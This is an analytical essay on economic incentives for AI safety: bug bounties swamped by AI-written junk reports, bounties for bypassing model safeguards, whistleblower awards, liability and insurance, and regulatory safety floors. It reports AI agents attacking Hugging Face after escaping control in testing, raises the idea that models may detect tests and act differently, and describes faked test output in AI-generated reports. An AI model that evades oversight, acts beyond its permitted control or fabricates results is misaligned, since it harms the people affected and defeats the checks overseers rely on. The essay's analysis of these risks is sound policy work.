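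These findings are compatible with Google's. Many people report flaws they find by chance, and doubling the reward won't make them find more. Professionals can choose where to search, so a large increase for the most valuable flaws may attract them even if the typical programme gains little from paying more. All these figures come from a time when finding a flaw and writing a convincing report took skill and effort.

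### When a report costs almost nothing

If a junk report has a 1% chance of earning $5,000, it is worth $50 on average, so anyone who can produce one for less gains by sending it. A person who needs a day to write a report won't bother, but a person with an AI model may be able to produce one for a few cents. The vendor bears most of the cost. If checking a report takes two hours at $100 an hour, the vendor spends $20,000 to check a hundred such reports, of which one, on average, earns the reward.

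Requiring a deposit targets junk reports better than lowering the bounty, which would also discourage serious work. The deposit costs most to people whose reports usually fail. If the vendor keeps it whenever it rejects a report, someone who sends junk loses the deposit 99% of the time. A deposit above about $50.50 then makes junk unprofitable on average, even if writing the report costs nothing. As with licence fees, the deposit should rise with the prize, so a $10,000 bounty would need a deposit of about $101.

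An honest researcher whose reports are valid 60% of the time would lose an average of about $20 per report if each rejected report forfeited a $50.50 deposit. Cantina, a bounty platform, avoids this by refunding deposits on good-faith reports that are rejected and keeping them only for spam and low-effort AI reports, as Oyama and colleagues describe. The deposit's effect then depends on the reviewers' judgment. If they mistake half of all junk for honest error, the deposit has to double to about $101 to deter junk equally well. The vendor also shouldn't keep the forfeited money, because it would then profit from treating honest mistakes as spam.

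Other platforms limit how many reports researchers can submit. Immunefi lets newly registered researchers send one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment, and Code4rena bases its limits on a researcher's record. These limits do little if a person can freely open new accounts, since each account gets its own allowance.

### What happened at curl, GitHub and Google

The best-documented flood of reports went to curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and many other devices. The project paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed the top prize for leading everyone to claim that the flaw they reported was critical. The share of reports that described a real security flaw fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). One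 report described a fault in a function that didn't exist and included faked test output. Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. People he banned could return under a new name the next day. The project ended its bounty in January 2026.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October the junk reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models were also improving, and their effects can't be separated by timing alone. The total number of reports did not fall for long. In recent months curl had received hundreds, all written with some help from AI and most accurate. Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day. His slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), say that assessing each one takes "hours to days".

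The small curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that volunteers can share the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. He isn't worried that people will rate serious flaws too low and report them publicly, because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

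The curl project asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and in November the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The service rated 44 of them as low severity. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that someone else would probably have found and reported them if curl had not asked. When searching takes this little effort, a bounty pays for reports the project already has plenty of. The project lacks people to check those reports, so money would do more good if it were spent on reviewers.

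GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but divided researchers into two groups from 27 July 2026:

| Severity | Open to everyone | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers earn an invitation with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers without a sufficient record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions. Someone whose reports are valid 60% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one valid report in four, compared with 4% for someone sending junk that is valid 1% of the time. The limit separates the two groups fairly well, as long as each person has only one account. The higher rates for invited researchers give good researchers a reason to protect their reputation. The low public rates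 make junk less profitable, but they also reduce what a talented newcomer earns for a first discovery.

Google's bounty for open-source software covers projects such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in these products because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google promised an update in early 2027. In the meantime, Google is directing researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

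Curl, which had stopped paying for reports, said its junk reports had almost disappeared. Months later, Google, which still paid, was still complaining of invalid ones. This fits the $50 calculation, but it compares only two organizations, and they may count invalid reports differently, because a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security flaw. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It now asks for short reports with a demonstration that its engineers can reproduce.

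### What entry costs do to honest researchers

Requiring proof, deposits or identity checks makes it harder to take part. Attackers avoid these requirements because they never submit a report. Oyama and colleagues add an entry cost of this kind to the race between researchers and attackers, along with the vendor's cost of processing reports. In their model, researchers join only if they expect to gain more than the entry cost.

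In their main example, raising the entry cost from 0.1285 to 0.175 cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, while the number of attackers stays at 10. The vendor has fewer reports to process and pays fewer bounties, but attackers win the race more often. Whether the vendor gains depends on its triage burden, meaning the cost of processing the reports that a unit of search effort generates:

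| Triage burden | Vendor's cost with low entry cost | Vendor's cost with high entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

The two costs are equal at a burden of about 0.211. The higher entry cost hurts the vendor below that threshold and helps it above. The threshold is in the model's units, so a vendor can't convert it into dollars per report. It rises with the damage a successful attack would do, from 0.118 when the vendor loses 10 to 0.849 when it loses 100. Vendors with the most to lose should therefore be the most reluctant to deter researchers.

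The threshold also applies only if the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its bounty never gains from the higher entry cost, because it could reduce the number of researchers more cheaply by lowering the bounty.

A more basic limitation, which Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules it examines. It also assumes that attackers find most flaws first. With more plausible assumptions about how often they do, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the higher entry cost becomes worthwhile for more vendors. Attackers and researchers may also look for different flaws, in which case losing a researcher helps attackers less. The model is better evidence that entry rules have a hidden drawback than that the drawback outweighs the benefit.

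A vendor can use its own records to check whether a rule's savings outweigh the loss of valid severe reports. Oyama and colleagues show that a rule has certainly helped if it saved more than the cost of a severe attack multiplied by the drop in the number of these reports. For example, if a rule saves $300,000 a year and the vendor receives two fewer valid severe reports, the rule has certainly helped if an attack would cost less than $150,000. If an attack would cost more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not find the two unreported flaws. The success rate of the remaining researchers is a poor measure of whether the rule helped, because it rises when their competitors leave.

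### Planting a bug on purpose

Researchers may also stay away because they doubt there is anything to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that the vendor insert a bug and offer a prize for finding it. The planted bug is worthless to the vendor, but it gives researchers a better chance of earning something, and those who search for it may also find real bugs.

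Suppose there is a 20% chance that a real flaw exists, and a researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Searching costs the researcher $300. A $1,000 prize for the flaw is worth only $100 on average, so the researcher doesn't search. The vendor could instead offer $750 for the real flaw and $250 for a planted one that the researcher has a 90% chance of finding. These prizes are worth $75 and $225 on average, which together just cover the cost of searching.

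The vendor could also attract the researcher by offering $3,000 for the real flaw alone. Its average payment would be $300 either way, but planting a bug lets a vendor that can promise only $1,000 get the same search. Gersbach and colleagues find that planting helps most when the vendor has a small budget, places a high value on finding real flaws or thinks they are likely to exist. One planted bug is enough, because money set aside for planted bugs attracts researchers most when it all goes to the bug that is easiest to find.

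In their model, a researcher either searches or doesn't, and a single search may reveal both kinds of flaw. Real researchers might look only for the easy flaw and stop once they find it. Planted bugs also address a shortage of searching, which is the opposite of curl's problem. They could still help a vendor sort reports, because it can immediately recognise a correct description of its own bug and give that person's other reports priority. But an AI tool might find the planted bug too, so finding it wouldn't prove that a person had checked the other reports. The vendor also has to keep the planted bug out of the version its customers use.

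### Bounties for flaws in AI safeguards

Some AI developers pay for reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards. In October 2023, Google began offering rewards for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, including ordinary security bugs. In the first year, it received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000 (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). About one report in six led to a product change, similar to the rate across Google's bounty programmes. Google therefore paid roughly $2,000 for each report that led to a change, but these figures don't show how many serious weaknesses remained.

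Reports of dangerous model answers are harder to price than reports of ordinary software flaws. An engineer can usually confirm a software flaw by running a demonstration, but whether a model's answer is dangerous may depend on what the person asking could have learned elsewhere. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude answers already available online and harmful uses already possible with other tools. This limits payment to cases where the product adds to the danger, but reviewers then have to judge what was available without it.

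It can be unclear what counts as a new discovery, since two people may get past an AI safeguard with different wording but exploit the same weakness. Paying for every variation gives researchers a reason to split one discovery into many reports, but defining a weakness too broadly may leave later researchers unpaid for useful work. Fixing a weakness in an AI safeguard can also take much longer than patching a program, and until it is fixed, others could use the report to exploit it. Developers therefore have good reason to require secrecy while they work on a fix, but secrecy with no end date would let them leave the weakness in place.

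### Rewards and protection for insiders

Outsiders can test a product, but usually only an employee can know that a company hid a bad result or ignored its own safety rules. An employee who reports this also has more to lose than a bug hunter, who doesn't depend on the vendor for a salary.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs one of the largest whistleblower award programmes. Under a law passed in 2010, a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person. These payments show that insiders provide information the SEC can use, but not how many would have come forward without a reward or how much fraud the programme deterred.

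The SEC receives unhelpful reports in bulk too. Of nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 came from just two people. The SEC pays only after a successful case, so a worthless tip has almost no chance of earning money, but an honest informant may wait years to be paid. Paying informants a share of the penalty could also tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it, so the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

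An employee of an AI company can claim an SEC whistleblower award for reporting a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about a product's safety. Reports of dangerous conduct that breaks no securities law don't qualify. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to sign agreements giving up their right to such awards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers but does not pay them. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate.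 The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other staff have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. In the European Union, general whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Adding SEC-style rewards to California's law would achieve little without larger penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000. An employee who has $3 million in unvested shares and sees a 10% risk of losing them by reporting has an expected loss of $300,000. If a report has a one-in-four chance of leading to a penalty, the award would have to be $1.2 million to make up for that loss. Better protection that cut the risk of losing the shares to 2% would reduce the award needed to $240,000.

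## Liability and insurance for harm a developer could not pay for

Fines under California's transparency act are capped at $1 million, so halving a 1% yearly chance of paying one is worth at most $5,000 a year to a developer. Liability can provide a much stronger incentive because the payment grows with the harm. Harm to outsiders is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than whoever causes it. A developer that expects to compensate those people has a reason to prevent the harm.

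Under *negligence* rules, a developer pays only if it took too little care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for any harm it causes, so a court needn't decide how much care was enough. Suppose a developer is strictly liable for a catastrophe that would cause $100bn of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Extra care costing $0.3bn a year would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $1bn a year to $0.5bn, so society would save more than the care costs.

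A developer that could pay the whole $100bn would also save $0.5bn a year on average, so it would take the care. A developer with assets of $20bn can lose only $20bn, so care saves it just $0.1bn a year, and it skips the care. Such a developer is *judgment-proof*, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Doubling the legal damages wouldn't change its decision. Care would save the developer more than it costs only if the developer had more than $60bn to lose.

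### Which developers are judgment-proof

Trout (2025) reviews the economics of this problem in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that firms with limited assets take less care. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies, also found that compulsory insurance can help.

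A firm's current assets can understate what its owners have to lose. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If those profits were worth $50bn on top of the developer's $20bn, spending $0.3bn a year on care would save it $0.35bn a year, so it would take care. But a firm that is more afraid of failing commercially may take even less care than its assets would suggest. If that spending also raised the developer's yearly chance of losing to a rival and closing by only 0.1 percentage points, it would cost the developer another $0.07bn a year, and the developer would not take care.

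Trout finds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid an unexpected $20bn in 2025. Several start-ups probably couldn't have, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have only if investors had put in more money. He concludes, contrary to his earlier papers, that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. The biggest start-ups have grown much richer since, which strengthens his conclusion for harm of that size. However, he chose $20bn because it is about the most that insurers will cover for one company, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay.

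### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the developer to insure itself for the full $100bn. If premiums equal expected losses, the developer pays $1bn a year without the extra care and $0.5bn with it, so spending $0.3bn on care is worthwhile. Insurance replaces an unlikely loss, most of which the developer could escape through bankruptcy, with an annual premium. The law has to require the purchase because a judgment-proof developer gains nothing by insuring losses it would never pay. It also has to make the developer liable, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that had suggested insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

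The insurer must also be able to see how careful the developer is. If it can't, it charges the same premium however careful the developer is, so being careful saves the developer no money. Insurance then creates moral hazard, because the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when its own $20bn was at risk.

| Cover for a developer with $20bn | Yearly saving from care | Spends $0.3bn on care? |
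|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1bn | No |
| $100bn, premium depends on care | $0.5bn | Yes |
| $100bn, same premium either way | 0 | No |
| $20bn, premium depends on care | $0.2bn | No |

If the insurer mistakes careful developers for careless ones as often as the reverse, a developer still gains financially by taking care as long as the insurer is right more than 80% of the time. A deductible, which insurers often use to limit moral hazard by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss, can't solve the problem here because it would have to exceed $60bn and the developer has only $20bn.

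Even a uniform premium would deter some risky projects. Suppose a model earns its developer $0.7bn a year before any payments for harm. An uninsured developer would run it because it expects to pay only $0.2bn of the $1bn in expected harm each year. A compulsory premium of $1bn would stop the project. Trout defends crude pricing on these grounds. But the same premium would stop a model that earns $0.9bn, even though that model would be worth running with proper care, at a total cost of $0.8bn.

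The last row of the table is the most realistic, because Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20bn of commercial cover. Even if the insurer's premiums perfectly reflected the developer's care, the developer and insurer together would have only $40bn at stake, and the developer would still skip the care.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that if a catastrophe would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to guard against an even worse one. He proposes that courts add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond compensation, when a developer causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for and that has causes in common with such a catastrophe.

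Suppose related accidents have a 10% chance of happening each year, and the same care halves it. The catastrophe would leave $80bn of harm unpaid, an expected $0.8bn a year. To recover that amount from the smaller accidents, courts would have to add $8bn in punitive damages in each case. Care would then save the developer $0.4bn a year in punitive damages and $0.1bn from the catastrophe itself, a total of $0.5bn, the full amount that society saves. Adding $4bn per case would be just enough to make this precaution worthwhile for the developer, but with $8bn it would also adopt more expensive precautions that were worth their cost to society.

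The developer must be able to pay the punitive damages. If the related accidents had less than a 4% chance of happening each year, those damages would exceed $20bn, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The same precautions must also reduce both risks. Suppose a filter costing $0.1bn halves the chance of the smaller accidents but does nothing about the catastrophe. It saves the developer $0.4bn in expected punitive damages, a better return than the real precaution offers. Once the filter is in place, adding the real precaution would save only $0.3bn, which is what it costs.

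Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections to Weil's plan. This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Related accidents may be hard to identify, and courts would have to guess how closely they are connected to a catastrophe. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than precautions. A wrong guess could also easily defeat the plan's purpose. If a court put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would add only $0.8bn in punitive damages per accident, and the developer would not take the precautions.

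### A government insurer

Trout proposes instead that the government insure developers and charge them in advance. Governments already back private insurers of terrorism risk, and the US government used to indemnify nuclear operators. Under his scheme, anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee based on the model's risk. In the example, the fee would be $1bn without the extra care and $0.5bn with it, so the developer would have the same incentive to take care as under well-priced private insurance.

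A developer would know more about the risk than a government agency, but it has a reason to understate the risk because it wants a low fee. To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Respondents give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents say a disaster is likely when the average prediction was 20%, that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person expects to earn the most by answering honestly, provided most of the others are honest too.

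Developers would still have a reason to lie. If the fee depended on the average of 100 answers, a developer that changed its answer from 1% to zero would save $10 million. Trout suggests that the survey could pay more than that for honesty, or that the government could ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. With the second option, a developer might exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees, or developers might all agree to understate it. Trout would fine collusion and make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

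Even so, the survey rewards people for honest opinions, which may all be wrong. The choice of questions matters too. Trout points out that US nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more carefully didn't lower them. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. Unless the survey also covers each developer's precautions, taking more of them wouldn't lower the AI fee either.

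He would use some of the revenue for safety research. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability alone cannot ensure enough of this research, because other companies share the benefits. Trout proposes *quadratic financing*, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers each contributed $1 million, but only $4 million if a single developer contributed the full $4 million. The subsidy therefore favours research that several developers value, although developers could abuse it by backing one another's projects.

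### When insurance reduces harm

In his 2025 article, Trout looks at insurance more generally and argues that it can reduce harm despite moral hazard. His employer did not fund the research, he writes, though it would probably benefit if lawmakers followed his advice. The argument has four steps:

1. Insurance can reduce harm only where firms would otherwise take too little care.
2. AI developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders.
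3. Insurers are free of the pressures that make developers careless, and have ways to change what developers do.
4. Under the right conditions, insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. A developer with $100bn takes the right amount of care without insurance, and a policy could only weaken its incentive to be careful.

For the second, Trout points to competition for customers, the benefits rivals get from one company's safety research, and the damage one bad accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. He also expects a *winner's curse*, in which the developer most willing to push ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. As evidence of neglect, he cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority. The survey only measures opinions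 about priorities, but the result is consistent with the incentives he describes. He expects insurance to matter less for ordinary product faults, because customers already punish those.

The third step relies on insurers having different incentives from developers. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins, and it benefits from research that makes them all safer. It can inspect its clients, set conditions or refuse cover. European rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but a one-in-200-year loss, which forces them to think about rare disasters. Among other historical examples, Trout cites American factories, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers liable for injuries at work. Insurers' engineers and inspectors probably helped, but other improvements in factories may explain some of the fall.

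The fourth step is the least certain. Competing insurers may cut prices and skimp on inspections to win clients, and few will pay for research that also helps their rivals. Trout therefore wants a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, with one specialised insurer covering the few largest developers. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive's money comes from the parent, so it adds nothing to the $20bn at stake. His argument is a much stronger case for creating an institution that doesn't yet exist than for the AI policies that insurers sell today.

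### What cyber insurance achieved

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little for security.

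Cyber insurers could not rely on past claims to predict losses, because companies kept many incidents secret and attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Insurers judged a client's security mainly by questionnaire, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts lacked it. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing clients to less demanding competitors. Most therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little or nothing to lower them.

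Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes insurers supplying lawyers who keep investigators' findings out of later court cases, sometimes by discouraging the investigators from recording which defences were in place. To an insurer, halving the chance that victims can prove their case is worth about as much as halving the chance of harm. Trout agrees that insurers do this, and recommends disclosure laws, as well as strict liability for catastrophes so that insurers would gain less from disputing fault.

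The evidence that insured companies became more secure is indirect. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously, agree on several defences to require and make a profit. The profit is weak evidence of better security, since insurers can also make money by raising premiums or excluding the worst attacks from coverage. The spread of multi-factor authentication is more persuasive, but companies had other reasons to adopt it. Comparing break-ins at similar companies with and without insurance would be a better test.

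Trout expects insurers to find AI easier in one respect, because they can test a system cheaply by attacking it. But if a model can detect tests and behave differently during them, the results could mislead an insurer just as they could mislead a licensing regulator. Insurers may be better at pricing frequent, visible accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could probably model crashes of self-driving cars well, and Trout doesn't claim that past losses can predict catastrophes. Their main disagreement is over whether insurers with enough money at stake would find other ways to assess the risk.

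### Nuclear pools and mutual insurers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as its main example of insurers doing this successfully. It describes the American system, in which only a plant's operator is liable, regardless of fault. The operator's liability is capped, and it must carry insurance. Insurers pool their capital in American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect plants. The pool has a monopoly on this liability cover, so an operator can't switch to a more lenient insurer.

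Nuclear operators also own a *mutual*, an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares lessons among them. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

A mutual gives companies a reason to police one another. Suppose five developers with $20bn each agree to cover one another's catastrophes, so that together they could pay the full $100bn. If one of them takes the extra care, it saves itself $0.1bn a year and the other four $0.4bn. The mutual therefore has good reason to require these precautions, which cost $0.3bn and save its members $0.5bn in total. However, a single catastrophe would ruin all five companies, and a flaw common to their models could cause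 more than one.

Critical incidents at American nuclear plants fell by more than a factor of ten, according to Trout, who gives insurers a good deal of the credit. But a government regulator oversaw the same plants, and the whole industry feared another accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

He also reports that in the 1970s insurers put the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, within a factor of ten of what happened. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate is impressive given how little data they had, but a factor of ten could still be too large an error for AI. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a $100bn catastrophe at 0.1% would cut the premium by only $0.05bn for precautions that cost $0.3bn.

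Developers in an AI mutual would have to admit inspectors who worked partly for their competitors, and a dominant group could use safety conditions to hold back a rival. US law exempts insurers from many competition rules, but Trout notes that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If the industry did not form a mutual, he proposes that the government require catastrophe cover and push insurers to provide it through a joint pool.

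Trout would cap developers' liability well above what they could pay themselves, but low enough to keep premiums affordable. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond $200bn would lead to more care. In the $100bn example, the cap would have to be above $60bn, which is three times what he considers commercially insurable.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risk faster than they are learning to price it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older cyber and liability policies that don't mention it or charge for it. Some of these policies may still pay for AI accidents, but they don't encourage policyholders to prevent them. About half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey,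 only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In April 2026 The Information reported that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes the result as regulation "by withdrawal". A business that uses AI without cover has more reason to be careful or demand safer products, because it bears the losses itself. But exclusions don't make a judgment-proof developer more careful, and they make its victims less likely to be compensated.

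Large developers also struggle to buy enough cover. According to Trout, insurers have balked at covering multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts fear. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from many policyholders at once. An insurer can't spread that risk simply by selling more policies.

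Trout and colleagues believe that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and test systems directly. For larger disasters they suggest a developers' mutual, government support and *catastrophe bonds*, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Several of them work for insurers, brokers or AI developers. Cover in the billions would be useful for ordinary commercial accidents, but is far below the $60bn needed in the example.

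### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If that is right, OpenAI could have anticipated some legal cost, but it may have thought the cost too small or too unlikely to matter. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

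The attack did little lasting damage compared with a catastrophe. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. The attack is therefore close to the kind of accident for which Weil would have courts make developers pay extra, but California's suit does not seek money for the greater harm that might have happened. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. It also seeks court orders to end the alleged practices and the danger to the public.

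These remedies would affect future incentives in different ways. OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far higher if the court also counted every customer misled about safety. Taking away profits deters violations only if detection is almost certain, because a company caught half the time still profits overall. A court order to change its practices could do more, since OpenAI would have to comply whatever the cost.

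The suit may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, and the larger number it gave investigators now appears in the case against it. Other developers may decide it is safer to keep fewer records, the same response that Schwarcz and Wolff describe among cyber insurers' lawyers. The state could counter this by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

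Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's effects on the public is closer to ordinary liability. It alleges negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. His wealth would add little towards a $100bn loss, but the threat of liability would directly affect someone who can approve more spending on precautions.

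### Harm that leaves no one to collect

Compensation requires a surviving claimant, a working court and a developer with money. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave none of these, so the developer's expected payment for it would be zero however high the legal damages were. Private insurance would not help either, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for human extinction, and a premium based on expected claims would therefore include nothing for it.

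The people who run a developer would also die, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they may think the danger negligible, or accept a risk to themselves for the chance of great wealth or influence, and their own deaths would be a tiny part of the harm.

Any financial deterrent must therefore take effect while someone can still collect. Punitive damages for smaller accidents could do this, and so could Trout's government fee. He acknowledges that governments would also be judgment-proof after such a disaster, and that the fee would amount to a tax on risk. Its size would depend on a risk estimate that no past disaster could confirm. If one expert put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and another at 10%, their recommended fees would differ by a factor of a thousand. A government could avoid setting a fee by requiring specific precautions before training or release, but it would still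 have to judge which precautions were enough.

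## Minimum safety rules for model providers and the firms that use their models

A government that requires precautions must also decide which company has to take them. Many AI products involve two companies. A *model provider* develops a general-purpose model, does some safety work, and sells access to the model. A specialist firm then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice, and does more safety work. The simplest rule is a *floor*, a minimum level of safety that the finished product must reach. A floor can lower safety if it lets the provider leave more of the work to the specialist.

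### How a weak floor can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this problem in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their model, the two firms first agree how to share revenue. The provider then chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the specialist sees that level of safety and may raise it. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises in proportion to final safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution to safety. A firm that would lose money withdraws, and then neither firm earns anything.

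Suppose each point of safety brings in revenue of 1, adding x points costs x²/100, and the two firms share revenue equally. Without a floor, the specialist adds 25 points however safe the model already is, because another point would cost it more than its 0.5 share of the revenue. The provider also adds 25. Final safety is 50, and each firm earns 18.75 after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 40 points. The product already has 50, but the floor changes what happens if the provider invests nothing. The specialist then has to add all 40 points itself. That costs it 16, and its half of the revenue is 20, so it still makes a profit of 4 and stays in business. The provider also receives 20, at no cost, which is more than the 18.75 it earns by investing without the floor. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls to 40. Without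 the floor, if the provider had invested nothing, the product would have had only 25 points and the provider would have received only 12.5.

| Floor for provider | Floor for specialist | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| None | 100 | 29.3 | 100 | 41.4 | 0 |
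| 50 | None | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

In this example, any floor between 37.5 and 50 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than before. A lower floor would bring the provider too little revenue to make neglect worthwhile, and a higher one keeps the product at least as safe as it was. But if the specialist alone faces a floor as strict as 100, the provider contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. The specialist would then withdraw if its costs were slightly higher than the provider expected.

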